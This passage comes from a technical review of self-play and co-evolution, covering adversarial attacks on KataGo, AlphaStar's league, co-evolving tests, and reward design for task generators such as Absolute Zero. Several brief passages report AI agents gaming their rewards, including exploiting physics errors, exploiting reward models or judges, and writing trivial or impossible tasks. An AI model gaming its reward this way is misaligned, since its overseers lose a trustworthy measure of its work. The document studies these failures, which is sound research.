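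Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills were useful for anything else. They gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same kind of arena and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks. When the task was to build a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, concluded that the agents had the skill but could not use it in another setting without a lot more training. Baker and colleagues also thought that the arms race in this arena would probably never produce more than the six strategies.

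### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A Go program can play far better than the best professionals and still be easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues showed this with KataGo, a freely available successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns by self-play in much the same way. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to its parameters.

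Wang and colleagues' first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the mechanical scoring rules gave KataGo no points for a large area that contained a few of the adversary's stones. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the whole ring. This adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the time.

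KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99% confidence, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games, learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help, and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

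Researchers measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how far the best possible opponent can push a player's expected result below the minimax value. A minimax strategy has an exploitability of 0. If the sides alternate, KataGo's 97.3% loss rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. KataGo was therefore very far from the equilibrium that idealized self-play would reach.

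*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that self-play itself is a likely cause. Both players judge positions the same way, so they have the same blind spots. If neither sees that a ring of stones is in danger, neither attacks it, and the training games contain little evidence that the danger matters.

Several attempts at a defense have failed. KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues later won 56% of games against a version with more than twice as much of this training, even when it ran 65,536 simulations per move. They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly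 gives away two stones and then cannot recapture.

They also ran a nine-round arms race, in each round training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. By the end, each side could generally beat the other's earlier versions, but the final adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 simulations. A fresh adversary, trained outside the loop with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 simulations. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either.

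The nine-round experiment shows that a co-evolving system's record against its own past opponents can be misleading. The defender looked nearly secure because it lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. Only a test against a new opponent from outside the loop showed how little its defense generalized.

### Stratego and the state of game-playing in 2026

Self-play has spread to games with much more hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stratego program called Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

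Looking ahead is harder in Stratego than in Go because the program does not know what the opponent's pieces are. Ataraxos uses a second network, trained on its self-play games, to generate plausible guesses. It plays out candidate moves under each guess, estimates how well they turn out, and adjusts its choice. To keep training from cycling through the same strategies, Sokota and colleagues make large changes to the strategy and strongly discourage extreme strategies early on, then reduce both as training continues.

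The same methods produced the best programs yet for Hanabi, a card game in which all players cooperate, and for dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. The minimax theorem for two players covers neither game, so self-play can succeed without the theorem's guarantee. But without that guarantee, developers have to test whether the resulting program works with the partners and opponents it will meet.

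*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) reports similar results with a much simpler method than earlier strategy-game programs used. In the two-player version of Generals.io, players build armies and search for each other's base on a mostly hidden map. The program played only against its current self and earned reward only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

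At the start, an equal opponent was not enough, because two players moving at random on a full-size map rarely found each other's base. Almost no games produced a winner to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore first placed the bases two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages as the program improved.

Beating people does not show that either program is hard to exploit. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that could not adapt, a serious test by human standards. But Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before the team trained an adversary to look for one.

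### Arguments for and against transfer

The main argument for taking self-play beyond games is that human examples are limited. Silver and colleagues point out that expert data can be expensive or unavailable, and may limit how well a system trained on it can perform. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) makes the same argument about robots. The company trained a model to play soccer against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as the only objective, and then moved it to a humanoid robot. This is encouraging evidence that skills learned through simulated self-play can transfer to a physical robot, although Skild AI published videos and no measurements of how well the robot plays. The company wants to extend the method to homes and construction sites, which usually lack the opponent and score that soccer provides.

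In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues more generally that an agent in a closed system, where it receives no new information from outside, can master any desired ability if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants. Its experience must cover everything the observer cares about. It must also have enough computing power and memory, though Schaul expects this limit to be temporary if computing keeps getting cheaper.

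Schaul's example is a system for proving theorems. It contains a proof checker, a collection of statements to prove, and an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each new verified proof. The agent can also invent intermediate results and save them for later. The observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still unsolved when Schaul wrote. The system might find one by proving more and more of the statements, with no further human input. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty, because the checker supplies reliable feedback.

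Most uses of language have no checker. Schaul argues that none of the training methods then in use for language models could replace one. Next-word prediction relies on real text, but it does not match what users want and cannot go beyond the data. Human preferences match what users want by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on those preferences can run without people, but the agent can learn to exploit it. Reinforcement learning corrects an agent's behavior in response to feedback, but it cannot correct the feedback itself. Schaul proposes using many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule.

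These conditions also help explain the failures in games. KataGo's feedback was always correct because the rules determined the winner, but its self-play games did not cover the positions that the ring attack creates. In hide-and-seek, the agents explored widely and found possibilities the designers had not imagined, but the reward did not distinguish clever tool use from exploiting a physics error. A language model that trains against itself with another model as judge could easily have both poor coverage and unreliable feedback.

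Other researchers have doubted that skills learned in games would be useful elsewhere. Igor Mordatch, who worked on hide-and-seek, told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to imagine an agent for Go or the video game Dota starting to solve real-world tasks, but thought hide-and-seek gave its agents more room to grow. The computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski doubted that the hide-and-seek experiment was useful. Marc Toussaint, another computer scientist, asked whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them animals' ability to deal with unfamiliar situations.

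The mixed results on the five transfer tasks support these doubts for agents that know only one game. They are weaker evidence about language models, which start with broad knowledge and can train directly on the tasks people want done. For these models, the more serious obstacle, which Schaul identifies, is finding feedback that stays reliable as they learn to maximize it.

### Four domains compared with games

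Formal proof comes closest to Go. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, and a valid proof stays valid whoever examines it, so the prover needs no minimax guarantee. But formal proof has no opponent to keep the difficulty right. Two equally strong provers will both prove an easy theorem and both fail on a very hard one. Something else has to choose the statements to prove, and some of those will be false, trivial or different from what a mathematician meant.

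Code shares these gaps and has a less reliable judge, because a program can pass every test and still contain an error. General questions may be ambiguous or have no trusted answer. In essay writing, a copy of the model can always serve as an equal opponent by writing a rival essay on the same subject. But no rule determines which essay won, and the model can learn to exploit a judge's preferences in a way that it can't exploit the rules of Go.

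| What games supply | Formal proof | Code with tests | Question answering | Essay writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that decide every result cheaply | Yes | Mostly; tests can miss errors | Only with a trusted answer | No |
| An opponent that keeps the difficulty right | No | No | No | Yes, if someone can judge the winner |
| A score that captures the whole goal | Mostly; trivial theorems also pass | Partly; working code can be hard to maintain | Partly; a correct answer can have bad reasoning | No |
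| Tasks that are always valid | No; statements can be false | No; tests can contradict the description | No; questions can be ambiguous | Mostly; few subjects rule out an essay |
| Exact results for each step | Yes | Yes, by running the code | Rarely | No |
| Success that does not depend on who the other party is | Yes | For the cases tested | Usually, for factual questions | No; readers differ |

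## Choosing opponents so that gains are not lost

The simplest opponent for a learner is a current copy of itself. A developer can also use past copies, or a separate population that earns reward by finding the learner's faults. This choice affects whether the learner keeps its old skills as it gains new ones.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used a fault-finding population to design sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers at two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For lists of 16 numbers, a method from 1962 needed 65 steps, which its inventors conjectured was the minimum. Other researchers reduced this to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, Green found a 60-step network, which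 was still the shortest known when Hillis wrote.

Hillis's program evolved 65,536 networks on a grid. Every network started with the 32 opening steps that most of the best-known designs share. In each generation, the program tested every network on a random sample of lists, discarded the half that sorted the fewest, and bred neighboring survivors with occasional mutations. The best network after up to 5,000 generations had 65 steps. Hillis saw two reasons for the poor result. The population settled on a few designs that could not improve without first getting worse, and almost every network soon passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer separated good networks from better ones.

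Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that the network at its grid location failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it spread among the parasites, and networks with the flaw became less common. The best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than Green's. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas runs with them were still changing after tens of thousands.

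Hillis reported the best network from each method but not how often each method succeeded. Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, ran each kind of search 100 times on a different problem. They evolved rules for updating a row of 149 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A good rule turns every cell to 1 if most cells started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. The search found the most sophisticated kind of rule in 2 of the 100 runs when the test rows were generated randomly, and in 86 of the 100 when the test rows evolved too.

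Pagie and Mitchell could also see why. Many mediocre rules look for a long block of identical cells and spread it across the row. This often gives the right answer because rows with many 1s are more likely to contain long blocks of 1s. As the tests evolved, they came to contain misleading blocks, and rules that relied on blocks began to fail. But Pagie and Mitchell also found evidence that tests aimed closely at the current rules can make the final rules less general.

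### Disengagement in a game of larger numbers

Co-evolution often works less well than this. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduced a set of "number games" to study its failures in isolation. In the simplest, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the larger number wins. The players' scores depend only on whom they beat, but the experimenter can see from the numbers whether any player is improving.

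In the university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble describes competition between two populations of 25 players. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents. With only one opponent per player, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning that the contests no longer gave either population a basis for selection.

Suppose the solvers are 88, 90 and 93, and the tests are 8, 10 and 12. Every solver beats every test, so the solvers all score 1 and the tests all score 0. The solver at 93 is no more likely to reproduce than the one at 88, and the test at 12 is no more likely to reproduce than the one at 8.

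Mutation continues even after selection has stopped. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) uses a version in which a player is a string of 100 binary digits and its number is the count of 1s. Each digit has a 0.5% chance per generation of being redrawn at random. If 1s and 0s are equally likely, a solver at 90 loses an average of 0.2 per generation at first and falls to around 70 after about 140 generations. Meanwhile, the tests drift up from 10 toward 50. The two populations may eventually meet again, but by then the solvers will have lost most of their gains. A language model trained with GRPO is better off here, because a group of identical rewards produces no update.

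Disengagement is more likely when one side has the easier job. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge simulated this by giving each redrawn digit a 75% chance of being a 1 in one population and only a 25% chance in the other. Both populations improved at first, then disengaged. When the odds were equal, both reached 100.

### Over-specialization, forgetting and cycles

In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in the position where the two differ most. A player with one 10 and nine 2s beats a player with ten 5s, because it leads by 5 in one position and trails by only 3 in the others. Noble reports that populations in this game specialized in a few numbers at a time and never produced a good all-round player.

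Specialists also forget skills they aren't using. While one number decides most contests, the other nine can fall without causing the player to lose a match. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) gives the example of tennis players who evolve against opponents with slow reactions. They hit the ball harder and harder, and lose the accuracy and stamina they would need against anyone else.

The results can be intransitive if each match is instead decided by the number on which the two players are closest. Suppose each player has two numbers, with A = (1, 6), B = (4, 5) and C = (2, 4). A and B are closest on the second number, where A wins 6 to 5. B and C are also closest on the second number, where B wins 5 to 4. C and A are closest on the first number, where C wins 2 to 1. Players like A can therefore replace a population of players like B, even though A's numbers add up to 7 and B's add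 up to 9. According to Noble, selection in this game sometimes lowered the players' true quality while they went on winning matches.

In rock-paper-scissors, if each new player trains only against the latest winner, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the cycle never ends. Each new player beats its predecessor, so a training log would show only victories. In earlier attempts to co-evolve rules for the 149-cell problem, the tests similarly alternated between rows with mostly 0s and rows with mostly 1s, while the rules alternated between always answering 0 and always answering 1.

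Now suppose that each new player chooses the move that scores highest against the whole history, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If two moves tie, it avoids the previous player's move. The history starts with one rock, so the next player chooses paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper is again the best choice, with a win and a draw. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors both score 1, so the next player chooses scissors to avoid repeating paper. After 6 players the history contains 1 rock, 2 papers and 3 scissors, and after 96 it contains 31, 32 and 33. The history approaches one-third of each move, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average.

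This method is called fictitious play, or fictitious self-play when the opponents are past copies of the learner. AlphaStar's developers, quoted in Inverse, used the same game to explain why they adopted the method. But the newest player still always plays a single move, so anyone who knows that move can beat it. The training makes the mixture of players hard to exploit, so a developer who releases only the latest model may lose much of the benefit.

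### Mediocre stable states

Sometimes both sides settle at a poor level, which researchers call a mediocre stable state. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players that take turns playing white. If everyone deliberately loses as black, everyone wins half their games, just as they might if they all played well.

It can also happen without any cooperation between the two sides. Suppose one population generates coin tosses and the other predicts them. The ideal predictor guesses at random, so no generator can exploit it. But if half the predictors always say heads and the other half always say tails, the average score is still 50%, even though each predictor would lose every time to a coin that always landed on the other side. Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically for this problem, but found that preserving variety in the populations could help when combined with a method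 called reduced virulence.

One way to preserve variety is to divide the reward for beating an opponent among all the players that beat it. If 20 players beat the same opponent, each gets 0.05 of a point, while the only player to beat a difficult opponent gets a full point. This lets unusual skills survive even in players that lose most of their matches. The method needs no extra matches, but it produces a team of specialists, and someone still has to decide which of them to use.

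### Keeping a hall of fame

Rosin and Belew's hall of fame (1997) is the most direct remedy for forgetting. After each generation, the program saves the best member of each population. It scores new players against both their current opponents and a sample of the saved champions, so a player that has lost an old skill gets a lower score.

The archive grows with every generation. If every new champion plays all the previous ones, 100 generations require 4,950 pairings and 1,000 require almost half a million. Sampling opponents reduces the number of matches but makes it easier to miss a lost skill. Cartlidge also points out that as the archive fills up, current opponents make up a shrinking share of it, and training becomes more like training on a fixed set of tests. A hall of fame can also narrow the range of skills that a population develops.

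Later versions are more selective. In one that Cartlidge describes, a player enters the archive only if it beats every current and archived opponent. The other population stays frozen until such a player appears, so the side with the harder task gets more time.

Mutation can destroy a good solution even when selection favors it. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, calculated how much mutation two co-evolving populations can tolerate. Suppose 25% of pairings between the populations are at the equilibrium, and selection alone would raise this to at least 40%. To stay above 25%, mutation must leave a pair unchanged more than 62.5% of the time, because 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. A developer can use this limit to set the mutation rate before a run. The guarantee covers only games with a strict equilibrium, where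 either side would do worse by changing its choice alone, so it does not apply to rock-paper-scissors.

### Rewarding tests for losing sometimes

Hillis's parasites earned the most by defeating every network they met, which is also how populations disengage. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed a different reward in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). They took the idea from natural parasites, which can lose their own livelihood if they kill their hosts. If a test defeats a share $x$ of the solvers it meets, its reward is

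$$f(x, v) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where $v$, the virulence, is between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest when $x = v$.

| Share of solvers defeated | Reward at $v = 1$ | Reward at $v = 0.75$ | Reward at $v = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At $v = 1$ the tests keep their original ranking, so the hardest ones still score highest. At $v = 0.5$ a test that everyone fails scores zero. Many of the rewards that developers now give to task generators also peak at intermediate difficulty.

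Reduced virulence takes almost no extra computing, because it only recalculates scores that the program already has. It has to start early, because once every test defeats every solver, all the tests get the same reward whatever $v$ is, and selection again has no differences to act on. The developer also has to choose $v$ without knowing how lopsided the contest will be. A later version adjusts $v$ in every generation, lowering it when the population wins more than 56% of its contests on average and raising it when the population wins less. According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, this version evolved good sorting networks with much less computing than one of the more efficient archive methods.

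Substitution of the fittest acts when the gap between the two populations' average scores widens. It replaces some of the leading side's best players with some of that side's worst, and does the reverse on the trailing side. With a gap of 0.5, it replaces about a quarter of each population. In the larger-number game, it kept the populations engaged more reliably than automatic virulence did and found solutions about as well. A drawback is that it discards some of the leading side's best players, which may matter more in a domain where good players are hard to find.

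### Training against a calculated mixture

Fictitious play gives every past player equal weight, including early ones that are no longer a challenge. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that calculates the weights instead. It plays all the strategies in its pool against one another, works out an equilibrium mixture from the results, and trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture. It then adds the new strategy to the pool and repeats.

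In rock-paper-scissors, this takes three rounds. If the pool contains only rock, the next strategy is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next strategy is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each one-third of the time, and no new strategy can do better than break even against that mix.

Real games take much longer. A pool of 20 strategies has 190 pairings. If luck affects the results and each pairing needs 100 games, the program has to play 19,000 games before it can calculate the mixture. Every new strategy also needs its own training run, which usually finds a good response but not the best one, so the process can stop improving while weaknesses remain.

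### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and command hundreds of units at once. Many of the game's strategies beat one another in cycles. DeepMind (2019) compared its solution, a league of agents, to a player practicing with friends who try to expose the player's flaws rather than beat everyone. The league had three kinds of agent, and KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes whom each kind trained against.

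| Agent | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all past players, especially those that often beat them | Win against everyone |
| Main exploiters | The main agents | Find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiters | All past players | Find flaws that the whole league shares |

From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter can then return to its starting point, an agent trained on human games, and look for a different flaw. It does not need to play the whole game well, because the main agents have to counter its trick even if it is weak otherwise. AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

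This approach needs a great deal of computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league, with one main agent and four exploiters, that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at 1/30 of its rate. Its agents kept getting stronger, but within five days they were using only a narrow range of strategies. To restore variety, the developers went back to human games and trained six starting agents on different styles of play. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter a particular goal to pursue and reported that such exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses.

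Training against exploiters, which are opponents trained to find a player's flaws, does not guarantee a robust player. KataGo trained against such opponents in a nine-round arms race, and a new adversary from outside the loop still beat it.

### Why cycles are widest in the middle

Some games need a more varied pool of opponents than others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared games such as Go and StarCraft II to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at roughly that skill level beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players are so bad that differences in style hardly matter. It is widest at middling skill, where players know enough to have distinct styles but each style has a weakness that another can exploit. It narrows again near perfect play because few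 weaknesses are left.

Suppose a game has rock, paper and scissors styles at middling skill. A learner can beat a pool of opponents that all play rock by switching to paper, without becoming more skillful. To beat a pool that contains all three styles, it must find a better strategy. Beating a pool is therefore evidence of progress only if the pool covers the cycles at its current level. Variety matters most in the middle of training, and the strongest players may need fewer opponents.

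Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a broad class of games has this shape and found it in nine real games, all two-player and zero-sum. Essays and advice may not have it. Two good essays can appeal to different readers, so variety may not narrow among the best essays.

### Competing programs written by a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) also applied these ideas to programs that language models write, using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, run in the same simulated memory, which typically has 8,000 cells. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' instructions, and the last one running wins. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for an enemy before they attack.

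In a battle of $N$ warriors, $N$ points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. Warriors therefore score more by surviving longer and by eliminating others early.

Kumar and colleagues first trained warriors against fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by people, the language model GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to a program over 1,000 steps. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

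In each round of the co-evolving version, the model writes and modifies warriors, and the one that does best against the previous champions becomes the next champion. The program sorts candidates by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting and kept only one candidate, each round produced worse results.

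They ran this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. Champions from later rounds beat or tied more of them, and one beat about 80%. The improvement across rounds appeared whether each round used only the latest champion as the opponent or a longer history of champions. Even with the shorter history, earlier champions could still influence a round because all of them were among its starting candidates.

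The longer history had a clearer effect on cycles, which are groups of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer cycles with a history of ten champions than with a history of one. Some reduction is expected because the longer history directly rewards a warrior for beating more of its predecessors. The results against human-written warriors are better evidence that the champions improved in general.

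Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code remained just as varied. Part of the slowdown within a run occurs because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents, but that does not explain why separate runs moved toward the same behavior. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs, though it is what one would expect if fewer strategies work at higher levels of Core War.

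### What the remedies require of a judge

All the remedies depend on match results, but some need many more than others. Core War's simulator always correctly determines which warrior is still running, and a computer can run thousands of battles. Measuring how general one warrior was still took 317 simulations of 80,000 steps each.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Needs a cheap and trusted way to score a match? |
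|---|---|---|
| Sharing rewards among winners | None | Trusted, but no extra matches |
| Reduced virulence | None | Trusted, but no extra matches |
| Hall of fame | Matches against old champions in every generation | Yes, and the scoring must stay the same over time |
| Policy-space response oracles | Every pairing in the pool, plus a training run for each new strategy | Yes |
| League with exploiters | Several agents training at once | Yes |
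| Digital Red Queen | Battles that include past champions, for every candidate | Yes |

Reduced virulence also gives some protection against bad tests. A test with a wrong answer key may defeat every solver, in which case it scores zero at $v = 0.5$. But an ambiguous test that half of the solvers fail by chance still gets the maximum score.

An unreliable judge does the most damage in a league, because an exploiter earns reward for winning, and fooling the judge may be easier than finding a real flaw in the main agent. If an essay-writing exploiter discovers that the judge overrates confident claims, it will win by making more of them. The main agent will then lose to the exploiter until it also makes more confident claims.

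## Rewarding the task generator for useful difficulty

An exploiter in AlphaStar's league had to play StarCraft II well enough to beat the main agent. A task generator that is rewarded whenever the solver fails can win more easily, by writing a task that nobody could complete. For example, a false theorem earns as much reward as the hardest true one and is much easier to write, but the solver learns nothing from it. Developers have tried many rewards that favor difficult tasks without favoring impossible ones, and generators have learned to exploit several of them.

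### Difficult but not impossible

The reward for causing failures is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solve rate, so it is highest when no attempt succeeds. The simplest remedy is to multiply it by $s$. The result, $s(1-s)$, is half the chance that two attempts at the task have different results, so it peaks at a solve rate of one-half, where the solver's training signal is also strongest. Cartlidge and Bullock's reduced virulence gives the same formula multiplied by four, $4s(1-s)$, when $v = 0.5$. Another remedy is to set the reward to zero when no attempt succeeds and keep it at $1-s$ otherwise.

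| Solve rate $s$ | $1-s$ | $s(1-s)$ | $1-s$, or zero if unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both remedies give no reward for impossible tasks, but they reward rarely solved ones differently. Under $s(1-s)$, a task that the solver completes half the time earns more than twice as much as one it completes an eighth of the time. Under the other rule, the harder task earns more. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the rewards of several systems. R-Zero, which writes mathematics problems without human examples, uses $1 - 2|s - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which also peaks at one-half. It has no answer key, so its $s$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer.

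Every one of these formulas needs $s$, which a developer can only estimate from a few attempts. Suppose a task has a true solve rate of 5%. The chance that eight attempts all fail is $0.95^8$, or about 66%, so two times out of three this useful task earns the same zero as an impossible one. When one attempt does succeed, the estimate jumps to 1/8. If the true solve rate is $p$, the rule in the last column gives an average reward over eight attempts of

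$$1 - p - (1-p)^8$$

The expected reward is 0.29 for the 5% task and reaches its maximum, 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. So in practice, a rule that nominally favors the hardest solvable tasks favors tasks that the solver completes about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, the 5% task would go unsolved only 4% of the time, and the maximum would move to a solve rate of about 6%, but measuring each task would take eight times as much compute.

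PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares two solvers instead. Its generator lays out mazes and other simulated environments, and both solvers attempt each one. The generator's reward is the second solver's score minus the first's, an estimate of the first solver's "regret", or how much better it could have done. If the second solver completes a maze in six of eight attempts and the first in one, the reward is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The reward is zero for a maze with no exit, where both solvers fail, and for an empty room, where both succeed. The method requires training a second solver, and it can't distinguish a solvable maze that defeats both solvers from an impossible one.

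POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes random changes to obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker instead of rewarding a generator. It keeps a new course only if an existing walker's score on it falls between a lower and an upper limit. Each course has its own walker, and POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses in case a skill learned on one helps with another. Using random changes avoids the risk that a generator learns to exploit the limits, but POET has to generate and discard many unsuitable courses because it doesn't learn to produce better ones.

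### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds every task from a program, so that running the program supplies the answer. A single language model is both generator and solver. One round works like this:

1. The generator sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a short Python program and an input. The program might remove duplicates from a list and sort it, and the input might be [3, 1, 3].
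2. Python runs the program and records the output, [1, 3]. If the program fails to run, the loop discards it.
3. The loop hides one part and asks the solver for it. In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. In induction, it gets inputs and outputs and has to write the program.
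4. The solver makes several attempts, and Python checks each one.
5. The generator earns $1-s$, or nothing if every attempt failed, and the solver earns reward for correct answers. A training step then updates the shared model for both roles.

The check is reliable, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth solving. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Zhao and colleagues reported that the generator tended to write trivial programs such as $f(x) = x$, which returns its input unchanged. The formula should discourage such tasks, since the generator earns nothing when the solver always succeeds, but it evidently wasn't enough.

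It is also unclear how much the generator's reward contributes. *CompassPlay* (2026) ran the Absolute Zero loop on a seven-billion-parameter coding model for 200 steps, which raised its average score on three coding benchmarks from 46.6% to 56.9%. In another run, the model still wrote the tasks but was trained only to solve them, and it reached 55.0%. This solver-only run scored slightly higher than the full loop on five mathematics benchmarks, with 48.0% against 47.7%. There was only one solver-only run, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from practice on programs rather than from rewarding the generator for difficulty.

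### Self-Guided Self-Play

Generators can take a long time to find the flaws in their rewards. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had, with a fixed goal of proving as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. The theorems were in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every proof. Other researchers had translated most of them automatically from ordinary mathematics problems, which sometimes produces false statements, so Bailey and colleagues removed statements that an existing prover could disprove or that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. They also removed those that existing provers could prove easily.

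The Self-Guided Self-Play method starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. One copy is the solver, one is the generator, and the third is a "guide" that scores the generator's work. In each round, the generator writes a simpler, related theorem for each one the solver hasn't yet proved. The solver then attempts every original theorem and every new one eight times. It trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

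The generator's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. The difficulty score is $1-s$, or zero if all eight attempts failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. The guide rates how useful the new theorem would be for proving the original ($u$, from 0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is ($c$, from 0 to 4) and whether it has unnecessary premises ($d$, 0 or 1). If $c$ is 3 or 4, the guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is

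$$\max\big(0,\; u + (2 - c) + (1 - d)\big)$$

Suppose a new theorem has a usefulness of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary premises, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The guide's score is 6 and the difficulty score is 0.75, so their product is 4.5. If the conclusion were a messy combination of unrelated alternatives, the product would be zero no matter how difficult the theorem was.

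After 6.3 million generations, the small model had proved more of the 3,323 theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times as large, proved with four attempts per theorem. The comparison is uneven because the small model's total counts every theorem it proved at any point in training, and 6.3 million generations is about 1,900 per theorem.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative because both methods start from the same small model. Bailey and colleagues estimated each method's ceiling by fitting a curve to its growing share of proved theorems. The estimated ceiling was 7% higher for Self-Guided Self-Play than for the best method that trained on the original theorems alone. That method left 1,346 of the theorems unproved after 4 million generations. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of those, although it had 8 million generations.

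### What happened without the guide

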